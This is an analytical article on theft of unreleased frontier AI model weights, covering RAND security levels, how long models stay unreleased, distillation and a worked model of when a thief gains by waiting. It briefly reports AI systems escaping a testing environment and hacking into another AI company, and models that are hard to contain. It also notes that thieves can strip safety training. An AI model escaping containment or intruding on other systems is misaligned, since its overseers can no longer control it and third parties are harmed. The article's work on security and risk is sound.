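# Theft of unreleased and internally deployed frontier AI models

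## How a frontier model is made, kept and stolen

Theft of unreleased frontier AI models is the unauthorized copying of frontier models that their developers have not made generally available. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, such as the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Developers keep every frontier model in-house for some time before release, and some models are never released. A model is stored as computer files, and thieves who copy the right files have most of what they need to run it.

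The most important files hold the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. The weights and the code that runs them make up the working model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the research organisation RAND whose terms companies and later researchers have adopted, put the weights of a frontier model at terabytes of storage. Producing them takes computing power, data and years of research. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. An estimate from the same period put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

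### From training run to release

Development begins with pretraining. A training program gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next token with the token that follows, and adjusts the weights to improve the prediction slightly. The program repeats this an enormous number of times. The pretraining data for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a reasoning model that Google released in August 2025, included web documents, code, images, audio and video, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025).

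Before a training run starts, the developer has the training data, the training code and the architecture, which is the structure that the weights will fill. During the run, the developer regularly saves checkpoints so as not to lose weeks of work to a hardware failure. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights, sometimes with the extra data needed to resume training from that point. The last checkpoint of pretraining is the base model. It continues text fluently, but it is not yet a good assistant and has usually had no training to refuse requests.

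Post-training then turns this text predictor into a useful assistant or agent and teaches it to refuse harmful requests. For Deep Think, Google DeepMind used instructions paired with good responses, records of which answers people preferred, examples of tool use, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) on problems that take many steps of reasoning. Each round produces a new set of weights, so the developer ends up with the base model, several intermediate versions and a few candidates for release. The release candidates are worth more to a thief than the earlier versions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that capability gains come increasingly from post-training, although larger pretraining runs still help.

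Testing overlaps with all of these stages. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains that finishing a pretraining or post-training run may trigger tests, which may cover several candidates for the same version. Outside testers worked with an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro that was similar to the one customers received. The tests also require unprotected models. Google DeepMind measured Deep Think's dangerous capabilities before adding some of its safeguards, which are measures against misuse that a developer either trains into the weights or runs alongside the model, such as filters on inputs and outputs. An internal council then reviewed the results and decided whether to release the model.

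By then employees may already be using the model. Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model for research, coding or other work, and it can begin before testing ends and continue indefinitely. If the developer releases the model, it usually keeps the weights on servers it controls, and customers send requests through an app or a programming interface. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and RAND notes that there is then no longer any point in guarding particular copies.

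RAND lists five environments where a model needs protection: training, research, internal deployment, the public interface, and the premises of an outside organisation that runs the model. A model can be in several of these environments at once, as a different file in each.

### Four kinds of loss

News reports use the word "theft" for losses that have little in common. The most relevant one for unreleased models is the copying of weights. Exfiltration is the unauthorized movement of data, here weights, out of the developer's control. The developer keeps its own copy and may never notice that another was made. It cannot delete or switch off a copy on someone else's machines, or see what the new holders do with it.

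A thief who stole the weights of Deep Think would leave behind most of the safeguards Google DeepMind lists for it. The company trained the model to avoid dangerous answers, added protections to the surrounding system, monitored use and suspended abusive accounts. Monitoring, suspension and filters that run around the model work only because every request passes through Google's servers. The trained refusals would remain in the stolen weights, but Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, pointed out that a thief can remove safety training afterwards. Bengio and colleagues also warn that stolen weights may lack any mitigations.

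Unauthorised use differs from theft in that the model stays on the developer's servers. An intruder with a borrowed login gets answers but no copy of the model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (Bearman, 2026) recounts how outsiders reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview in this way in April 2026, through a contractor's access. The intruder may do real harm with the answers, but because the model still runs on the developer's machines, the developer can record the requests, apply its filters and close the account.

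Companies also lose code and research secrets. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology, and in March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming application. Thiergart cites a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents on chip design. Such losses can be as permanent as the loss of weights, because a competitor that learns a good idea can't be made to forget it. They are also harder to prevent. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a companion to RAND's study of weights, stresses that research know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and that some of it can escape through a single conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

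Stealing the methods used to build a model might also save a thief years. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. The thief would still have to find chips and data and train a model.

Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, allows a model to be imitated without a break-in. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to the US Congress on behalf of an industry body, describes a "student" model that acquires the capabilities of a "teacher" without its safeguards. The student may be less capable than the teacher. The teacher's developer can watch for suspicious patterns of requests and cut them off while the copying is under way, but it cannot recall the student once it exists.

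The terminology is most confused around distillation. In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of using it on a large scale to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). That accusation concerns the models' outputs. Townsend's *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (2026) also concerns outputs, despite its headline. It reports that researchers at Xint found a flaw at OpenAI that let them move reasoning traces, the intermediate text a model produces on the way to an answer, from one model to another, which might make distillation cheaper. Even RAND includes distillation among its 38 ways of attacking a model's weights, which makes some sense because a good enough imitation serves a rival's purposes. But only copying the weights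 puts the developer's own complete, working model where the developer can neither monitor nor recover it.

### Security levels and where companies stand

RAND's study defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker each can withstand. Each level has a benchmark, a set of measures that RAND's researchers judged to be roughly the minimum for reaching it.

| Level | Attackers a system at this level can probably stop | Some measures in the benchmark |
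|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Staff reach weights only through software that makes copying difficult; two independent layers of security |
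| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

The limits on outgoing data at SL4 rely on the size of the weights. Sending one terabyte out of a building takes less than a day over a connection of 100 megabits per second. At one megabit per second it takes about three months, which gives the defenders time to notice. The limits don't protect a research secret of a few lines, because it can be sent almost instantly over either connection.

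The levels are based on expert judgement, drawn largely from interviews with 32 specialists. The specialists largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require. Their views on the higher levels ranged from the belief that the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker to the belief that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. It also warned that a single poorly guarded copy can undo otherwise comprehensive security. This is a problem for companies because developing a model requires many copies.

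Companies disclose little about their current level of security. On 1 August 2025 Google DeepMind stated in the Deep Think model card that its security measures were "aligned with RAND SL2". Its safety framework required this level for a model that might give significant help towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so the statement shows that the company met its own requirement but not whether it exceeded it. The statement also predates two revisions of the framework, in September 2025 and April 2026.

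Outsiders have offered broader estimates. Thiergart, who co-leads a task force that wants to make SL5 available to American AI companies, guessed in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some well behind. By spring 2026 Bearman put frontier companies broadly at SL3. Bearman also credited Anthropic with one SL4 measure, allowing only approved programs to run, and with limits on outgoing data, though these are enforced in the network rather than in hardware, as RAND recommends.

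The estimates are consistent with gradual improvement, but they are informed guesses, and Thiergart said that no public statement settles the matter. If Bearman is right, a frontier company could probably keep out a criminal gang or catch a disgruntled employee, but it could not count on stopping a routine operation by a major intelligence agency, let alone one a government had made a priority.

### The public record

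Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. A limited search of 2026 news coverage found no confirmed case since, though this does not establish that none occurred. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* that OpenAI acknowledged in July 2026 that its AI systems had escaped a testing environment and hacked into another AI company. Such an intrusion is not in itself evidence that any weights were copied.

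Weights have certainly escaped through leaks, which differ from theft in that someone who received the files legitimately passes them on against the developer's wishes. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, referring to Meta's Llama and a model from the French company Mistral. These cases are good evidence that a developer cannot recall a copy, but little evidence of how hard it is to break into a company and take one.

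Leaks are also far more likely to be discovered than espionage. Posting weights on the internet reveals the loss, while a state that wants a rival's best model for its own use has strong reason to keep the theft secret. RAND's researchers note that the most persistent intruders typically go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security specialists they consulted said that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public. The lack of known cases is therefore fairly good evidence that no criminal group has publicly released a stolen frontier model, but much weaker evidence that no intelligence agency has stolen one.

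## Kinds of unreleased model and how far ahead they are

Developers hold models back for different reasons, so some unreleased models are stronger than anything on sale and others are no better. What a thief gains therefore depends on which model they take. Unreleased models fall into five kinds, based on who can use them and what the developer plans to do with them.

| Kind | Who can use it, and what the developer plans | Example |
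|---|---|---|
| Awaiting release | Staff and testers; the developer intends to sell it | OpenAI's Astra in August 2026 |
| Limited release | Selected outside partners; the general public has no access | Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 |
| Internal-only | Staff, who use it for real work; the developer has no plan to release it | Anthropic's Model 2 |
| Exploratory research model | Few people even inside the company; it exists to try something out | Anthropic's Model 1 |
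| Internal version of a public model | Staff or vetted users, with more access or fewer safeguards than ordinary customers get | Claude Mythos 5.1, the less restricted form of Fable 5.1 |

Limited release is the hardest kind to define. If a developer sells a model to fifty vetted firms, they can use it like any other product, but it still counts as unreleased because a spy or a rival can't just open an account. The vetting matters more than the number of customers. Mythos Preview was close to this case. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a model that staff used heavily and that was available to certain customers but not to the general public.

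Product names can also make one model look like two. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the testing report released with them, states that the two have identical weights. Fable 5.1 is on general sale with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos 5.1. A thief who copied Mythos 5.1 would therefore have the weights of a model already on general sale.

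The thief would still gain something, as the previous generation shows. The public could buy Fable 5 but not use its strongest cyber skills, because filters passed requests for help with cyber tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8. According to the system card text in *claude fable 5*, Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks, while the less restricted Mythos 5 scored far higher.

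A model that never goes on sale can also lose its lead when a comparable model is released. Anthropic at first considered Mythos Preview's cyber abilities too dangerous for the general public. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported that on 28 May 2026 the company said better safeguards would let it offer models of that level to all customers. Once a comparable model is on sale, the original's stolen weights offer little extra capability except what the newer model's safeguards block.

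### Model 2

The best-documented internal-only model is Model 2, which Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. SiliconANGLE reports that staff used it heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering tasks. Anthropic called it a "noticeable improvement on Mythos 5" for many internal tasks, but a smaller advance than Mythos Preview was.

*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, relays two conflicting measurements of the improvement. On CoBench, an internal test of research and engineering work, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. On the Anthropic ECI (AECI), the company's index of general capability, it was only about 1.5 points ahead.

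CoBench tests whether a model can diagnose problems that arose in Anthropic's own work. The model receives the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents as they stood on a past date, and must find the root cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Another model grades the answer against the cause the engineers identified. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Model 2's score was a little over a third of the way from Mythos 5's score to that threshold. Reaching it would not prove that a model could replace the researchers, because their job also includes choosing what to study and designing experiments.

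The choice of problems may also make the CoBench gap look large. According to thezvi, Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview already solved reliably. Removing easy problems lowers the scores and widens the differences between models. If half of a fuller set had been easy problems that both models solved, a gap of 12.5 points would have shrunk to about six.

CoBench scores don't track general ability closely either. Mythos Preview beat its successor, Mythos 5, by 4.5 points, even though the choice of problems put Mythos Preview at a disadvantage. Mythos 5.1 later scored slightly below Opus 5, although Anthropic's impression was that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5.1 may have scored lower because it ran shorter investigations, and working habits like this can change a model's score by a few points.

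The AECI combines results from many benchmarks into one number, on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130. Mythos 5.1 reached 162.0 in September 2026, so Anthropic's best released models had gained about 1.2 points a month. At that rate, a lead of 1.5 points equals about five weeks of progress, close to thezvi's estimate of a month. The uncertainty is larger than the lead, because Anthropic's 95% interval for Mythos 5 ran from 156.3 to 165.5. Opus 5, which was on general sale, scored 1.3 points above Mythos 5. By these figures, Model 2 was about level with the best model that anyone could buy, though figures from August and September are only roughly comparable because Anthropic recalculates the whole index each time it adds models.

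Specialisation is the most likely reason for the disagreement. thezvi guesses that Anthropic did not give Model 2 a full range of general skills because its purpose did not require them. A model that had improved mainly at diagnosing faults in one company's systems would score barely higher on an index that covers many subjects. If that is what happened, a thief who took the model away from those systems would lose part of its advantage.

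The benchmarks behind the index may also have become too easy to separate the best models. Anthropic's intervals extend further upward than downward, which fits that explanation. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that the company acknowledged its most concrete task-based tests no longer register gains in capability.

thezvi presumes that Model 2 is several releases ahead for internal purposes, because Anthropic compared its improvement with the very large one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. This reads too much into the comparison. Anthropic made it in order to explain that Model 2's improvement was smaller, which limits how large the lead could be and gives no minimum.

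### Models with a clearer lead

By July 2025, OpenAI had an unreleased model with a clear lead over public models in mathematics. The company announced that an experimental reasoning model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and that it would not release a model with that level of mathematical ability for several months. The result did not show how the model compared with public models on other tasks.

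By late 2026 unreleased models were solving problems that had defeated professional mathematicians. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased "research" version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. The proof is strong evidence of the model's ability. It is weaker evidence of the model's lead over public models, because measuring that lead would require giving a public model the same time, computing power and expert help.

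Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. Sources described the companies' unreleased models as "far more powerful" than the public ones. Insiders are well placed to know, but the phrase is hard to quantify.

Figures from Anthropic support at least the direction of the claim. On 4 December 2026, its chief science officer published charts of the company's progress in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, identified three unreleased models on the charts, from August, September and November. The November model scored markedly higher on general capability than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. This is better evidence of a general lead than the proof is, because Anthropic placed both models on the same index.

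OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret. In November its chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models, including an unreleased one, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before post-training, so lower is better. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

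In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the testing organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A lead of 0.04 equals nearly two years of progress at the old pace but only three months at the new one. When progress speeds up, an internal model can be much more capable than the public ones and still lose its lead quickly.

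A base model's loss is an unreliable guide to how useful the finished product will be, because it leaves out everything the model learns in post-training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had about the same loss, yet o1 scored 15.5 points higher on the AECI, which is about a year of progress at Anthropic's recent rate. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A stolen base model with a record low loss could therefore be less useful than a product already on sale.

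### Why companies hold models back

The most ordinary reason for not releasing a model is that it was an experiment. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory versions that it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of them. If so, the decision to withhold it is not evidence that it is dangerous or unusually capable. The kinds of unreleased model can also overlap, since staff came to rely on Model 2 for everyday work even though it was exploratory.

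Companies also cite danger as a reason to hold models back. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August 2026 because, Axios reported, the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. By November a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on sale. Mills describes a concern beyond misuse by customers. Researchers say the newest models are hard to contain even in internal tests, and people at both companies have debated whether to reserve future frontier models for internal deployment. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the possibility of theft is one reason to think so.

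Companies may also withhold more models as AI takes over AI research. A model that speeds up research helps its developer build the next model, so its benefits accumulate. If the developer sells access, competitors get the same help, and the developer has fewer chips left for research. The model could eventually be worth more as a private research tool than as a product. thezvi mentions not wanting to speed up rivals as one possible reason for withholding Model 2, though Anthropic has not given it as the reason.

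AI's share of the research is growing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

But Anthropic was not yet behaving as the argument predicts. It put Opus 5 on general sale, even though it rated Opus 5 as comparable to Mythos 5 at AI research in the model's system card. In September, Anthropic still saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. The incentive to withhold a model would be much stronger if it produced such a doubling, because access would then be worth far more to a competitor.

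Commercial pressure, however, encourages companies to release their best models, because a company that holds one back risks losing customers to competitors. Palazzolo reports in *Anthropic Readies Model That Reads Users' Intentions Better* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released more than a dozen new models in a single month in autumn 2026. Employees told Mills that they feared executives would put profit before safety.

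A company can earn money from a model without giving customers unrestricted use of it. Anthropic sells Fable with restrictions, and uses Mythos 5.1 to run Claude Security, a product that scans software for vulnerabilities. Some of the people Mills spoke to want companies to go further by keeping their most capable models internal and selling products for particular fields. Commercial pressure therefore gives companies a strong reason to release ordinary successors quickly, but less reason to release a model they consider dangerous or have built for their own use.

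### Which models are ahead

Anthropic's November 2026 model has the clearest general lead over the public frontier of any model with published evidence. The research version of Claude was probably ahead, at least in mathematics, as OpenAI's model had been in 2025. Mythos Preview was ahead in cybersecurity until Anthropic released models of similar ability. Model 2 was better than Mythos 5 at Anthropic's own engineering work, but about level with public models overall.

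Many other unreleased models are different from public models but not ahead of them. Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as a public model, and its advantage is what its users are allowed to do. Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, according to thezvi, and Anthropic did not expect to use it widely even internally. Developers train many such experimental models, so a thief who took an unreleased model at random might well get one no better than a model already on sale. To be confident of getting a better one, the thief would need to know which model the company's staff had found to be the best.

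## How long a finished model stays unreleased

The exposure window is the period when a model exists and thieves could copy it, but its developer has not yet made it generally available. The earlier in this window a thief copies the model, the longer the thief's lead over paying customers. The window ends at general release, and that date is usually public. Its start is harder to date because a model takes shape over months and companies seldom announce when they first had a version worth stealing.

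### When the window opens

For security purposes, the unreleased period should start at the first checkpoint with dangerous abilities, because from then on a theft could do serious harm. But a company learns of those abilities only by testing for them, and it may test late. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, based on tests run only a few days earlier, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model has critical cyber capabilities if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI did not disclose how long Astra had existed before those tests.

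The end of pretraining is a clearer milestone, though companies rarely publish that date either. The age of the training data gives a rough upper limit on how long a finished model stayed unreleased. Anthropic lists a knowledge cutoff (the point where training information ends) of June 2026 for Fable 5.1, which it released on 1 September. Weights containing information from June cannot be older than June, so the finished version was exposed for at most three months before release. Earlier checkpoints may have been exposed for longer.

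The easiest starting point to establish is a model's first internal use, and Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. According to Anthropic, staff could use an early version from 24 February 2026, and the company announced the model 42 days later, on 7 April. Those 42 days exclude training. If Anthropic had spent two months on post-training before 24 February, the period from the end of pretraining to the announcement would have been more than 100 days. A powerful checkpoint certainly existed before staff got access, because the company had seen signs of strong abilities during training and was worried enough to hold a 24-hour safety review first.

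Mythos Preview's window also has no clear end. Strictly speaking, it never closed, because the model stayed in limited release. A more practical end date is 9 June, when Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale, though with its strongest cyber skills blocked. That was 105 days after internal use of Mythos Preview began.

### Dated cases

GPT-4 had the longest known gap between completion and release of any frontier model with a published estimate. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that it spent roughly six months in internal use and safety testing. They believe the internal period has since become shorter, citing GPT-5, which outside testers had for three weeks. This is weak evidence of a trend because it compares internal use of one model with outside testing of another. They acknowledge that OpenAI may have tested GPT-5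 internally for longer.

The dates of outside testing give only a minimum for how long a model stays unreleased, because the company has the model before testers do. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, compiles published testing dates, collected with the help of an AI model and some spot checks. The testing organisation METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025, four weeks before release. Outside testers received Claude Opus 4.5 11 days before release and Claude Opus 4.6 12 days before.

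The record for GPT-5.6 begins on 26 June 2026, when OpenAI opened a preview to selected partners (OpenAI, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). METR (2026) published its tests of the final checkpoint of Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, on the same day, so OpenAI had finished the model earlier, but METR did not publish the dates of its access. Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) reports that general release was set for 9 July, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* confirms that the first versions came out in July.

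Only some of the dates are known for two other models from that summer. OpenAI gave selected organisations access to Astra on 3 September, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that other customers would get it within days. Anthropic's internal-only Model 2 existed by 15 July, which thezvi notes is the date the company's August risk report applies to. Axios reported the model's existence 30 days later, on 14 August.

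| Model | Earliest known date | Release | Length of window | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Outside recruitment of testers began in August 2022 | March 2023 | About six months | Exact start of internal use |
| GPT-5 | Outside testing, 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | At least 28 days | Internal use before testing |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Outside testing, 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | At least 12 days | Internal use before testing |
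| Mythos Preview | Internal use, 24 February 2026 | Partners only, 7 April 2026 | 42 days to the announcement; never closed for the public | Date of the first dangerous checkpoint |
| GPT-5.6 | Partner preview, 26 June 2026 | 9 July 2026 | At least 13 days | Internal use and dates of outside testing |
| Model 2 | In existence by 15 July 2026 | None planned | At least 30 days when disclosed | Both start and end |
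| Astra | In existence by 7 August 2026 | Selected organisations on 3 September 2026, others soon after | At least 27 days | Start of internal use |
| Fable 5.1 | Training data from June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | At most three months for the finished weights | Start of internal use |

GPT-4 was used internally for six months and Mythos Preview for six weeks. No other model has a published figure. The difference suggests that periods of internal use have shortened, but two models from different companies cannot establish a trend.

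### What lengthens the window

Safety testing takes up much of the time before release. OpenAI spent several weeks looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6's safeguards before the preview, and planned further testing during it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. Some testers have had much less time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

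Problems found before release can add weeks to the wait. After OpenAI's systems broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It then delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

The US government became another source of delay in June 2026. An executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for early government access to models whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold. Developers can give the government such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security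 Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

Holmberg describes the 30 days as coming before public release, but the order places them before the partners' preview, which makes the possible delay longer. If the government had used its full 30 days on GPT-5.6 and the 13-day partner preview had followed, the two steps would have taken 43 days. The order could add less delay in practice, because a company can run its own tests during the government's 30 days. The order also rules out using the scheme as a basis for compulsory licensing.

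On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended access for every customer to avoid difficulties in complying, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. The government eased the restrictions around the start of July, so Fable 5 was effectively unreleased again for about three weeks.

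Two White House offices next asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6 to approved partners, and an unnamed source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI submitted customers' names and the government gave feedback on them. OpenAI agreed but objected to making such a process permanent, arguing that it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the government's approach an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Without published criteria for approval, a company cannot predict how long a finished model will stay unreleased or plan its security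 around a release date.

Competition pushes developers to release models sooner, and it now includes Chinese models that anyone can download. But Delaney and colleagues warn that rivalry could make developers wait longer to release models that speed up AI research.

### Longer testing and the risk of theft

Testing a model before release protects the public from its flaws and from misuse by customers, but it does little against a thief, who can use the stolen weights without waiting for the tests to end. Longer testing also extends the period in which only the developer and any thief have the model.

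Suppose that a thief who has not yet copied the model has the same chance, *h*, of doing so each month. The chance that the model survives one month is 1 − *h*, and the chance that it survives *w* months is (1 − *h*)^*w*. If the model stays unreleased for *w* months, the chance that the thief copies it before release is therefore 1 − (1 − *h*)^*w*.

Nobody has published a good estimate of *h*, so the figures here assume 2% purely for illustration. At that rate, the chance of theft is 2% over one month, 4% over two, 5.9% over three and 11.4% over six. The risk would have been about 11% for GPT-4's window and just under 3% for the 42 days before the announcement of Mythos Preview.

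If the monthly risk of theft is 2%, a third month of testing raises the total risk by 1.9 percentage points. But the thief might have stolen the model after release anyway, so the delay risks only the theft premium, which is the extra value to a thief of an unreleased model's weights over what buying, distilling or waiting would bring. If an early theft does extra harm *P* to the public, the third month adds about 0.019*P* of expected harm. The month is worthwhile if testing prevents more harm than that, or roughly a fiftieth of *P*. If the monthly risk were 10%, testing would have to prevent about a twelfth of *P*.

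This slightly understates the harm of delay, because a thief who already has the model also gets more time with exclusive use of it. Even so, if the monthly risk of theft is low, a few more weeks of useful testing seem worth the added risk. If the monthly risk is high, the company should improve its security before it extends the tests, since the model would be badly exposed even in a shorter window.

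### Why the monthly risk changes

More people and machines gain access to a model as it moves from training to everyday internal use and then to outside testers, so it is unrealistic to assume a constant risk of theft. Publicity also changes thieves' incentives. For example, intelligence agencies could learn which model to look for from OpenAI's announcement that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities.

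In the same announcement, OpenAI promised stronger encryption and protection for the weights, isolated test environments and a pause on work that did not meet the new requirements. Eleven days later, many Astra training and testing jobs were still on hold until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company also introduced an initial period of restricted internal use before making Astra models more widely available to staff. Astra may therefore have been harder to steal in late August than in July, even though more people wanted it.

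Shortening the window before release would reduce the risk of theft by less if most of that risk comes early. An intruder who is already inside the company's network when a valuable checkpoint appears might copy it within days. Suppose the risk is 7% in the first month and 1% in each of the next five. The total over six months is 11.6%, close to the 11.4% that results from a constant 2% a month. Cutting the window to one month would reduce the total to 7% in the first case and 2% in the second.

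Strict limits on outgoing data make theft before release almost impossible. At one megabit per second, a thief could copy less than half a terabyte in 42 days, so the company could release the model before the copy was complete. The thief could finish the transfer afterwards, but the model would already be on sale to the public.

### Stealing now or waiting

An intruder who can reach the weights before training ends can either copy the current checkpoint or wait for the finished model, which is usually more capable. However, the intruder may lose access while waiting. If the finished model is worth *v* times as much as the current checkpoint and the monthly chance of losing access is *d*, waiting *m* months is better on average when *v*(1 − *d*)^*m* is greater than 1.

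Suppose the finished model will be ready in three months and will be worth one and a half times as much as the current checkpoint. If the thief has a 10% chance of losing access each month, the expected value of waiting is 1.09 times that of stealing the checkpoint now, so the thief should wait. At 15%, the ratio is 0.92, and the thief should take the checkpoint. The two choices have equal expected value at about 12.6%.

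An intruder who had access to Astra in July and waited to steal it might have lost that access in August, when OpenAI tightened its security. If the intruder had kept access, they could have taken a better model later, because OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August.

The value of the finished model also depends on how soon it will be released. A thief who waited until the GPT-5.6 preview began would have had the model only 13 days before the public did. A rival that wants a head start may therefore prefer to steal a weaker, partly trained copy several months earlier, if it can finish the training itself. A criminal who mainly wants to escape monitoring has more reason to wait, because a stolen copy remains unmonitored after the release.

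A thief could also copy the checkpoint now and return for the finished model. The second transfer risks discovery again, and if the developer notices the first, it will probably close the route the thief used. An internal-only model such as Model 2 has no release date, so the thief has no fixed deadline for deciding, although the model still loses value as public models improve.

### After release

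Release ends the exposure window, but thieves can still steal the weights. Delaney and colleagues judge that an internally deployed model is probably no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder. The chance of theft may therefore rise at release, while the theft premium falls. Rivals can also distil the model once they can buy access to it.

Stolen weights can keep some of their extra value after a model is released. When OpenAI put Astra on sale, it reserved the model's most advanced cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, so stolen weights could still have offered something that ordinary customers could not buy. A government can also take a released model off the market, as the Commerce Department's directive did with Anthropic's Fable 5 in June. Anyone who had copied the weights beforehand could have kept using the model while customers waited for it to return.

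## Why an unreleased model cannot be distilled, and what that adds to its value

Competitors can distil a released model by training on its answers, but they can't get answers from a model its developer keeps in-house. This makes the unreleased model's weights more valuable to a thief. How much more depends on what a competitor could have learned through distillation and how soon it would have caught up anyway.

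### How distillation works

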